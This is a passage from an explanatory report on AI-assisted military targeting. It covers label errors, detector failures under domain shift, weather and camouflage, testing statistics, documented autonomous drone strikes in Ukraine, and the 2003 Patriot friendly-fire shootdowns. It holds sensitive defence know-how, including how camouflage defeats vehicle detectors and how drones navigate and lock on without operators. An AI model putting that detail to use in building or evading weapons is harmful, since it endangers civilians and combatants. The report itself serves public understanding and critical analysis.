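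The calculation assumes that somebody knows who the 30,000 fighters are. In practice, people may disagree about whether to count a police officer employed by an armed group's government, or a man who stopped fighting years ago, and no test of the software can settle who is right. Suppose the army's 30,000 fighters include 5,000 police officers, and the software finds them at the same rate as the rest. Precision at the strict threshold is still 90 per cent by the army's definition, but a critic who regards the police as civilians would count another 4,500 names as wrong, which lowers precision to about 75 per cent.

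Reliable labels may also be scarce. Patrick Ball, of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, said there were "very few 'known terrorists'" to train and test the SKYNET model on, according to The Hacker News' *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (2016). He told SC Magazine that the learning method itself was a good algorithm. But a good algorithm cannot make up for having too few confirmed cases, and a false positive rate estimated from so few may be far from the true rate.

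Research on landmines shows how much labels can affect a measured score. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) corrected the labels in a public collection of 33,771 images used to train software to spot mines on the ground. They then trained five versions of one detection program on the corrected labels. On the same test images from familiar surroundings, these programs averaged 87.5 out of 100 when graded against the corrected labels and 43.0 when graded against the old ones. An army that grades its software against its own intelligence files has a similar problem, because mistakes in the files can make the software look better or worse than it is.

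Correct labels can also go out of date. Suppose a database correctly lists a set of military sites, and each year 1 per cent of the remaining military sites turn to civilian use. If nobody updates the entries, nearly 10 per cent will be wrong after ten years, even though no software has made a mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the main American targeting database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to enter information by hand. In the mid-2010s, some of the targeting data for places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When tension with North Korea rose in 2017, intelligence staff began updating several thousand old targets there, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. The database's more automated replacement is years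 behind schedule.

The entry for the Minab school had probably been wrong for about a decade, because Just Security dates the school's separation from the military base to between 2013 and 2016. Analysts reviewed the building several more times after 2019 without correcting the entry. Senator Kaine (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that the school had been on "lists of verified targets", but verification offers little protection if it only checks a target against the same old record.

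Real mistakes also tend to cluster, whereas the calculation spreads them evenly over the population. In the worked example, an average non-fighter has a 0.3 per cent chance of being on the list. But if half of the 2,910 mistakes fell on 10,000 rescue workers and journalists whose calls and journeys resemble those of fighters, each of them would have an almost 15 per cent chance. SKYNET apparently flagged Ahmad Zaidan, who ran Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau and often travelled to conflict areas to report. Running the software again would not clear him, since he would still fit the pattern. Erbacher recommends studying false positives as closely as real detections, which might reveal what the wrongly marked people have in common.

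### Why image recognition fails in unfamiliar conditions

The same arithmetic applies to software that recognises targets in pictures. An object detector draws a box around each object it recognises and gives the box a class, such as "tank", and a confidence score. As with scores for people, the user sets a threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more tanks but also mistakes more tractors for tanks.

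Researchers grade a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by people. They usually count a detection as correct if the class is right and the area shared by the two boxes is at least half of the area they cover together. They report precision and recall, their word for sensitivity. They rarely report a false positive rate because an image has no definite number of places where a tank is absent. Many studies also combine precision and recall across all thresholds into a score called mean average precision (mAP), for which 100 is perfect, so an mAP of 60 does not mean that the detector identified 60 per cent of the objects.

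Drone searches also produce many false alerts when targets are rare, because a drone searching for one person in a forest photographs mostly trees. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) describes a police search photographed from about 300 metres, in which software that looks for anything unusual had a precision below 3.5 per cent, meaning that more than 96 of every 100 alerts were false. Another system, which used a heat-sensing camera at about 35 metres, found 38 of 42 hidden people in 17 field experiments and gave one false alert on its planned flight paths. Height, sensor and terrain all differed, so neither result shows how well drones find people in general.

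A detector learns whatever distinguishes the objects in its training images, including incidental features of the setting. If most of the tanks in those images stand on bare earth, the detector may rely partly on the earth to recognize them. Its accuracy then drops when the surroundings change, a problem researchers call domain shift.

Lekhak and colleagues measured the drop for 35 versions of nine kinds of detector. They trained every detector on images of two types of replica mine on grass and gravel in Italy, then tested it on new Italian images and on American ones, in which the slope, viewpoint, distance and appearance of the mines also varied. Every detector did worse on the American images. The precision of YOLOv12-Small, which had the highest mAP in Italy, fell from 92 per cent to 46 per cent, and the share of mines it found fell from 85 per cent to 40 per cent. The mAP of RF-DETR-Large,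 the most robust detector, fell only from 88.0 to 79.9.

A buyer who saw only the Italian results would therefore have chosen the wrong detector for America. The safer choice, RF-DETR-Large, is also much slower. On the same powerful processor, it handled 22 images a second and YOLOv12-Small about 400, which matters for a cheap drone with a small computer. Another detector, D-FINE-XLarge, became more precise in America, at 98 per cent, but found only 36 per cent of the mines. In a weapon, that pattern would mean many missed targets and few wrong ones, whereas YOLOv12-Small would produce many of both.

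These programs were looking for mines to help clear them, and researchers have published less about detectors in actual weapons. A study from TNO, a Dutch research organisation that works on defence, is closer to that use. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. Its mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy out of 100, was 86.6 on similar photographs and 56.8 on 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles. Branches and netting reduced its accuracy most because they break up a vehicle's outline.

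The vehicles in the TNO photographs were mostly close and easy to see. The detector's main difficulty was telling types apart, such as a Russian T-90 tank from a German Leopard 2. A weapon that made this mistake could attack its own side. The team then used an image generator to paint camouflage onto some of the training photographs, which raised the score to 69.9. Putting plain black bars across the vehicles instead raised it to 62.6, so part of the benefit came from practice with partly hidden objects. The result is encouraging, but the study used one detector and a small set of photographs taken from the ground, and 69.9 is still about 17 points below the score without camouflage.

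Weather causes similar losses. When *ARMOR* (2026) added simulated bad weather to aerial test images, every model became less confident. With a fixed threshold, a less confident detector misses more targets, and a crew that lowers the threshold to compensate will get more false targets. Developers may not notice the problem if they test only in good weather. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) points out that two video datasets used to test drone-detection software contain no bad weather.

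Public accuracy figures for fielded military systems are scarce and old. According to the Kyiv Independent, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, or 30 per cent in snow. Maven has changed a great deal since then, but the comparison is still useful because it includes a human error rate, of about one in six.

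An enemy can also change conditions on purpose. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) tested camouflage designed to mislead detectors. The researchers edited camouflaged vehicles into new backgrounds with different weather and seasons, and the camouflage still worked. The test used edited pictures, so it is weaker evidence about a real vehicle seen from a moving drone. But an opponent who learns what a detector relies on can keep looking for ways to defeat it.

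More varied training helps, especially for changes that developers can foresee. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) used generated aerial images to adapt vehicle detectors to new regions, improving average precision by 4 to 23 per cent over training on the original region alone.

General-purpose AI models that can explain their answers make such mistakes too. In a simulation of drone defence, *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) showed pictures of civilian and hostile drones to three small commercial models released in 2025, and each model confused the two at least once. Gemini 2.5 Flash called one civilian drone hostile because of its "clear quadcopter design with propeller guards", features that many hobby drones have. An operator who read this plausible explanation without seeing the picture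 might well have believed it.

### What a clean test record can show

Before fielding a weapon, an army can test how often it attacks non-targets, such as buses and tractors. If the weapon is shown 300 non-targets and attacks none of them, its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may not occur in 300 trials.

Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, explains the rule of three. After *n* independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the weapon's failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. If the weapon fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*,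 so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

For 300 clean trials, the limit is 1 per cent. In the worked example, a false positive rate of 1 per cent would wrongly put 9,700 people on the list. A tester would need 1,000 clean trials to support the 0.3 per cent rate assumed in that example, and 30,000 to support a rate of 0.01 per cent. One failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent. Doctors use the same rule for rare complications, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* warns surgeons against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far.

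A demonstration in which a drone hits 300 tanks out of 300 provides evidence about its sensitivity, or how reliably it attacks real targets, but not about whether it would also attack a bus. To measure how often a weapon attacks the wrong targets, testers have to show it many harmless objects, including the ones that look most like targets.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary* states that the rule of three also needs independent trials and a constant probability of failure. Trials on a test range may not be independent. If a tester flies 30 trials at each of ten sites, and the trials at each site tend to succeed or fail together, the 300 trials provide little more information than ten. After ten trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. Video frames have the same problem, because hundreds of them may show one vehicle in one field. In an earlier landmine study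 described by Lekhak and colleagues, accuracy was 99.3 per cent on a test set only partly withheld from training and 71.5 per cent on one withheld completely.

War also changes the probability of failure. A weapon tested in summer may be used in snow, over towns that its developers never photographed, against an enemy who has studied it. The clean trials limit the failure rate only for conditions like those in the tests. If a fifth of the weapon's missions are in snow and it fails in 20 per cent of those, its overall failure rate is at least 4 per cent, even if it never failed in testing. Testers can reduce this problem by running separate trials in snow, fog and towns, but each condition needs its own 300 clean trials to reach the 1 per cent limit.

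Copies of a weapon share the same software, so their failures are not independent. If one drone mistakes a certain type of ambulance for a military lorry, every drone with that software is likely to make the same mistake until somebody changes the software. Testing then becomes a problem again, because the earlier trials used a different version.

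## How drones choose and strike a target without an operator

A small share of the millions of drones that Russia and Ukraine have launched at each other use onboard software to find or follow a target, though nobody has reliable figures, according to Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026). Most of these drones only follow a target that a pilot has picked, but a few appear to have picked their own. Investigators can struggle to tell the two kinds apart even when they have the wreckage, because the same camera and computer can do either job.

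### The stages of a mission

| Stage | Piloted drone | Drone that locks on | Drone that picks its own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Crew sends it to an area or a known target | Same | Crew also loads the classes of object it may attack |
| Navigation | Pilot steers by live video | Pilot steers, sometimes with software's help | Software follows a route |
| Search | Crew watches the video | Crew watches the video | Software scans the camera images |
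| Recognition | A person | A person, sometimes prompted by software | Software, using a target profile |
| Aim point | Pilot | Pilot marks it on the screen | Software |
| Terminal guidance | Pilot | Software | Software |

People make their last decision at launch when a drone picks its own target, whereas a remote pilot can wait to decide on a strike until something appears on the screen.

Navigation is difficult because the Russian and Ukrainian armies both jam satellite signals or broadcast false ones. A long-range drone may meet this interference more than 50 kilometres beyond the front, according to the Ukrainian defence ministry in RBC-Ukraine's *AI drones behind severing of key Crimea supply routes* (2026). Drones can navigate by camera instead. The onboard computer compares the camera's view of the ground with stored satellite pictures, finds where they match and corrects the course.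 Between matches it estimates the drone's position from motion sensors, and the estimate becomes less accurate until the computer recognises another road or river. The Estonian company KrattWorks developed an optical navigation system after jamming made its first drones for Ukraine obsolete within three months, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*.

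If a drone picks its own target, an error in its camera navigation becomes a targeting error, even though the navigation doesn't select the target. For example, if a crew allows attacks on lorries in a certain depot and the drone drifts over the next village, the software will search for lorries in the village.

A pilot searching for a target sees the whole scene and may notice things that no target profile contains, such as washing on a line beside the supposed barracks. Software checks each image only for the types of object it was trained to recognize, and unfamiliar scenery, weather or camouflage can mislead it. Once it finds a match, it chooses an aim point.

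In terminal guidance, the software keeps the chosen object in the camera's view and steers the drone towards it, correcting as the object moves. Basic tracking software follows the object by its appearance, without identifying what it is. It will track a bus as readily as an armoured vehicle, so it relies on the pilot to have identified the target correctly. If smoke or a tree hides the object, the software may lose it or switch to something similar nearby.

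The time between the last human judgement and the impact also varies widely. A drone that locks on from 500 metres and flies at 100 kilometres an hour arrives 18 seconds later. If a drone flies for ten minutes before it starts searching, its crew made their last decision at least ten minutes before the attack, about a place they may not have been able to see.

### Radar-homing weapons and the Kargu-2

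The oldest attack drones that pick their own targets, such as Israel's Harpy, detect and attack radars. A working radar is easier to recognize by its signal than a target is in a picture, because few other objects emit such signals. The target profile is therefore narrow, but the signal does not show who is standing beside the radar. A radar crew can also defend itself by switching the radar off.

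Recognising people or vehicles by camera is much harder. The first widely reported claim that a drone had hunted people this way concerned the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts on Libya described fighting there a year earlier between forces allied with the Tripoli government and those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down Haftar's troops and supply convoys as they retreated. It said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

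The panel's report does not establish that an autonomous drone killed anyone, although many news outlets presented the passage as the first such killing. The panel groups the Kargu-2 with remotely piloted aircraft and other loitering munitions, and does not attribute a particular death to any of them. Its sentence about data links describes how the weapon could work, but leaves open whether anyone used that mode in the attacks on the convoys. A Kargu-2 may have selected and killed people in Libya, but the report is evidence only that the weapon was present and that the panel believed it could do so.

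### Locking on after a person has chosen

The evidence for terminal guidance is much stronger, because the Russian and Ukrainian armies both use it openly. Russia introduced machine vision, software that interprets camera images, on its Lancet-3 loitering munition in the second half of 2023, and Ukraine demonstrated drones with it in March 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

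With what Ukrainian crews call target lock, a person marks the target for the camera and the software completes the attack. Pilots want it because they often lose contact with the drone just before impact. Jamming is one cause. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian regiment, told Business Insider that the way the drones are built is another, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. The Hornet, a medium-range attack drone, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can break the connection.

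VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one such attack near the village of Borysivka. A reconnaissance drone had found signs of a Russian drone team in some abandoned warehouses. Two pilots attacked with ordinary drones and lost both to jamming. A third crew then flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter with onboard guidance. The navigator checked the camera image against a digital map to confirm the building the crew had chosen. The pilot then flipped a switch to hand control to the software, which only had to reach the building. The Bumblebee lost its link near the ground but kept the building in view and exploded against the outer wall. A second drone filmed the impact, but nobody could tell whether the explosion had hurt any soldiers. According to the manufacturer's documents, Bumblebees had made more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025.

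Adding this function to a drone is fairly simple. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that Ukrainian units build many different weapons on the same small airframes by swapping parts. One of those parts can be the TFL-1, a guidance module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The module locks onto a target after the operator selects it, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*.

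Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's attack on Russian airbases in June 2025, is harder to classify. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft with drones smuggled close to the bases in lorries. When some drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along planned routes, and their warheads armed automatically when the drones detected their targets. People had chosen the bases long before, but it is unclear from Ukraine's description whether they had also chosen each aircraft.

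Published hit rates are rough. Bondar, the CSIS analyst, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of small attack drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Units with self-guiding drones may also have had better crews, so the software may not account for the whole gain.

The Ukrainian government has since run a more controlled test, described in the Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Seven companies each had up to three attempts. A drone had to fly two kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six companies passed, which required two hits.

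If attempts are independent, even a drone that hits only half the time has a 50 per cent chance of passing such a test by hitting at least twice in three attempts. At a hit rate of 70 per cent, the chance is 78 per cent, and at least six of seven companies with such drones would pass slightly more than half the time. The result is therefore consistent with Bondar's estimate but does not confirm it. The published criteria also covered only hits, not whether a drone would stay on the right vehicle when a similar civilian one drove past.

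The ministry also said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. It did not give the starting number or the number of failures, so the claim is evidence of growing use but not of greater accuracy.

### Ukrainian attacks with no operator

In June 2026, New Scientist reported a claim by Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, that a Ukrainian test of fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, two years earlier. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) repeats the claim. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, Kokhanovskyy said that ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched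 for targets.

Kokhanovskyy's description suggests an extremely broad target profile. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." If that is accurate, the crew distinguished targets from non-targets almost entirely by choosing the area, and the software would not have spared a medic or a man trying to surrender.

The evidence is mainly one man's word. He makes drones, so he has a commercial interest in the story, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out. The quadcopters sent back no video, so anyone who counted the dead must have seen them some other way. On the other hand, he gave his name and described something that Ukrainian policy forbids. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones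 to kill Russian soldiers* reports that Ukraine bans drones from targeting people in the final stage without human involvement, although officials were discussing with companies whether to loosen the rule.

Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated the trial. One academic took this as a sign that drones are more effective with people in the loop. That may be right, but the company may also have stopped because of the ban.

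A later admission by Mykhailo Fedorov is stronger evidence. Shortly after losing his post as defence minister, he told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in Russian-occupied Crimea in the preceding months. He said the drones had aimed at fuel depots and military equipment and killed no civilians. Fedorov was in a position to know about the tests, and his admission fits poorly with his government's official line. His assurance about civilians is weaker evidence because he had an obvious reason to give it.

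In May 2025, Fedorov announced the first combat use of a "mother drone", which carries two smaller attack drones up to 300 kilometres. He said the smaller drones could then find and hit aircraft or air defences by themselves, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's AI-powered 'mother drone' sees first combat use, minister says*. He did not make clear whether people had picked the individual targets before launch.

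Zhluktenko, by contrast, told Business Insider that every system now deployed keeps a human in the loop to a large extent. He and Fedorov could both be right if the army treats the Crimean flights as trials, although a trial that blows up a fuel depot is still an attack on the people there.

### The V2U

The V2U is a fixed-wing Russian attack drone in combat use since February 2025. Ukraine's military intelligence agency examined captured V2Us and concluded that they select targets autonomously, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine's Sumy Oblast*. The drone's computer is a Jetson Orin, a small module made by the American company Nvidia, mounted on a Chinese circuit board. The drone navigates partly by comparing live images with stored photographs of the terrain, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely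 by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

The first examples do not prove that Russia was using the drone without an operator. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, HUR found a camera, a satellite navigation module, a laser sensor that measures distance, and a radio relay that could have let a pilot control the drone. Salon reported that variants Ukraine recovered in late 2025 no longer had external communications, which makes remote control in those flights unlikely. Those drones could still have been flying to a fixed point rather than choosing a target.

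Ukrainian air defence experts have also said that some V2U tests covered only the last stretch of the attack. The name "V2U" therefore seems to refer to several versions, with different equipment and perhaps different software. There is reasonably good evidence that some versions can pick targets, but much less public information about what any particular V2U chose or whether it chose correctly.

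### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented attack of this kind took place on 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. A Molniya, a mass-produced Russian drone that resembles a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Kramer (2026) investigated the attack for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Bondar told Kramer that it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians.

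Investigators compared the wreckage with that of other Molniya drones found in the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they carried Jetson Orin modules. The data on the module was not encrypted. Ukrainian officials said they could see the terrain images it used to stay on course and read the code listing the types of object it had been trained to attack, including propane tanks. A Ukrainian drone expert said the developers had trained the software in virtual reality.

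Before the drone took off, people picked the city and the petrol station, loaded the route images and decided which classes of object the software would attack. Near the station, the software was to choose the exact aim point, most likely a propane tank. Whether that makes the drone an autonomous weapon depends on whether the target was the station or the tank.

The drone hit the wall of an apartment building near the petrol station before it could reach a tank, and exploded close to people who had taken shelter below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The three people therefore died because the drone failed to fly around a building, not because image recognition mistook them for something else. The planned route may have been too low, or the steering software may have headed for its target with the building in the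 way. A pilot with live video might have avoided the wall, but would still have been attacking a petrol station in a city. People chose to attack such targets. Local air defence officials said that Russia had repeatedly aimed its autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres.

A missing antenna is weak evidence of autonomy by itself, since a drone can follow a programmed route with decades-old technology. Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian version of the Times report, includes this caveat and adds that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip. That second claim is too strong, because this drone carried terrain images, and matching them to camera images also takes computing power. Together, the missing antenna and the chip show that the drone probably had no pilot, but only the list of target classes shows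 that it was meant to pick an aim point.

That list is also the part outsiders have had the least chance to check. The Times attributes the reading of the code to Ukrainian officials. Its reporters photographed modules from two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed Jetson Orins. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The many later news stories about the strike mostly repeat the Times and add little independent confirmation.

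Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russian autonomous weapons, especially ones with American chips, but its account is consistent. Investigators had found similar wreckage before 6 July, and Ukrainian officials date the first AI-guided Molniya tests to May. The city's defenders also act as if they believe the finding about target classes. Besides stringing up about 390 kilometres of anti-drone netting, they have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The drone very likely flew without a pilot, and its software was likely meant to choose the aim point. The claim that the aim point on this flight was a propane tank is an inference from the code.

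### Cheap computers

A Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars, starting at $249. Nvidia sells it to students, developers and start-ups, and Western drone companies use Jetson computers too. Besides the Molniya and the V2U, Ukrainian investigators have reported Jetson Orins in an upgraded Shahed attack drone called the MS001 and in the S-71M cruise missile.

Finding the module in a weapon reveals little about how the weapon works. United24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* reports that HUR's experts believed a Jetson computer made target recognition and terminal guidance possible in one upgraded Shahed. The same computer could process video for a distant pilot or match terrain for navigation. To learn what a weapon was meant to attack, investigators have to recover its software. The makers of the Zaporizhzhia drone could have prevented this by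 encrypting the software.

Export controls have had limited effect. Tom's Hardware reported that American controls on AI chips cover the powerful processors in data centres but not small modules like the Jetson Orin. Nvidia says it does not sell the modules in Russia, but resellers offer them widely and the company cannot track them after a sale. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reported that the Jetson Orin in the S-71M was made in March 2025, three years after the West imposed broad export restrictions on Russia. Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60 per cent of the foreign parts in Russian weapons arrive through China. A government could make such modules harder to buy in bulk, but the number needed for a few hundred experimental drones would be hard to notice among ordinary civilian sales.

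### Groups of drones

The Molniya that killed three people was flying with about five others, and Kokhanovskyy's test involved ten quadcopters. News reports often call any such group a swarm. In a stricter sense, the drones in a swarm exchange information and divide the work among themselves, for example by each taking a different target.

Neither group seems to have done that. Ukrainian air defence officials said none of the Molniya drones was transmitting radio signals, so they could not have coordinated by radio. Kokhanovskyy said there was no connection to his quadcopters at all. Each drone probably ran its own copy of the software, in which case nothing would have prevented several from diving at the same target.

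The best public evidence of drones coordinating in combat is a 2025 Wall Street Journal account, summarised by Firstpost. In it, three Ukrainian drones flew towards a Russian position at night, coordinated the timing of their strike and attacked without direct human intervention. The software apparently timed an attack on a position that people already knew about, which is useful but much more limited than finding and selecting targets as a group.

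At a Russian forum in 2025, developers presented Argus, a ground vehicle that carries several small attack drones to an ambush position and can release them for a group strike. An operator activates the drones remotely. In August 2025, the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research organisation, judged that Russian and Ukrainian systems still relied mainly on operators, despite claims about swarm AI and full autonomy.

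Coordination also usually requires radio links between drones, which an enemy can detect and jam, and avoiding dependence on such links is one of the main reasons for making drones autonomous. Drones that don't communicate avoid this problem but cannot easily divide targets among themselves. Armies can already launch many self-guided drones at once, and the attacks in Ukraine suggest that this is easier than building a coordinated swarm.

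### Claims about the war with Iran

Maven, the best-documented AI system in the American campaign against Iran, is decision-support software that ranks targets for people to approve. The campaign's heavy use of AI has nonetheless encouraged claims that the United States used autonomous weapons there. The Tomahawk missiles that hit the school at Minab had no pilot, but they flew to a location on an American target list. Small Wars Journal distinguishes the AI-assisted targeting of the Iran war from the reported Ukrainian test because, in current American practice, a person makes the final decision to engage.

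That describes how American forces are supposed to operate, not necessarily how they used every weapon. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban autonomous weapons, so it does not prove that nobody used one.

The claim could easily be true under a broad definition of autonomous weapon. American warships carry the Phalanx, a gun that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, like the Dutch Goalkeeper. If a crew switched a Phalanx to automatic against an Iranian missile or drone, the United States used an autonomous weapon in that war. The evidence about Maven does not support the far more serious claim that American drones searched Iranian territory and picked their own targets.

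## Whether human review catches the machine's mistakes

American commanders say a person makes the final decision about what to attack. That protects people from the software's mistakes only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong target and usually does. Much of the best evidence comes from air defence, where crews have supervised automated weapons for decades and official inquiries have reconstructed fatal mistakes almost second by second.

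### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information from outside the machine to correct it. An officer who checks a proposed target against the same phone records the software used will probably repeat its mistake. He also needs time to examine the evidence, the competence to interpret it, and the authority to refuse. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov used that authority in 1983 when he reported a missile warning as false. An officer who lacks any of these can still approve a target, so a complete log of approvals doesn't prove that anyone checked the evidence.

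One Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target. At that rate, one person can review 1,000 targets in just over five and a half hours. At 30 minutes each, the same list takes 500 hours. To finish it in a day, an army would need 63 analysts to each spend a full eight-hour shift on review.

The result also depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong targets that reviewers reject. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 targets are wrong. If reviewers catch 20 per cent of them, 80 remain. Even if the reviewers also approve every correct target, the share of wrong targets on the list falls only from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent. If they catch 80 per cent, 20 wrong targets remain.

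Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect. Even if each new reviewer independently caught 20 per cent of the mistakes the others had missed, it would take 11 reviewers to leave fewer than ten in every 100 undetected. In practice they would all read the same file and tend to miss the same mistakes, so 11 might do little better than one.

An army can't work out what share of mistakes its reviewers catch from how often they reject targets. If 10 per cent of the targets on a list are wrong, a reviewer who catches a fifth of the mistakes rejects 2 per cent of the list, the same as a perfect reviewer whose list is only 2 per cent wrong. To tell the two apart, the army would have to plant known mistakes and count how many the reviewers found.

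### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its radar tracks an object and its computer classifies it. According to MIT Technology Review, the crew see this classification as an icon on a screen. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the engineering psychologist John Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

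Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot's crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They fired in self-defence and killed both airmen in the Tornado, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

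The crew had little information to check the symbol against. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those that Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's transponder, which should have answered the query, had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see wider air traffic.

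The Ministry of Defence says the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two times may be measured from different moments. The British inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, concluded that a delay in firing would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

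The US Army had taught its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew that shot down the Tornado were fully trained, but mainly to recognise generic threats rather than to spot false alarms. The Army admitted in a briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to track everything else in the air. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A person had reviewed the machine's conclusion, as the rules required, but this did not prevent the shootdown.

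Commanders responded by leaving batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody brought a launcher back to ready. Hawley describes how this check failed later in the invasion. Radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," and meant only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for the missile, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

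An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the shot after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight. He had warned the Army in a 1992 paper about relying on the automatic mode, and an Army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units made 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two that destroyed friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same period, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, so Patriots shot down about 0.005 per cent of friendly flights. Even this low rate made mistakes a large share of engagements, because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

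The board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack but not this war, and it recommended giving operators more control.

### The USS Vincennes

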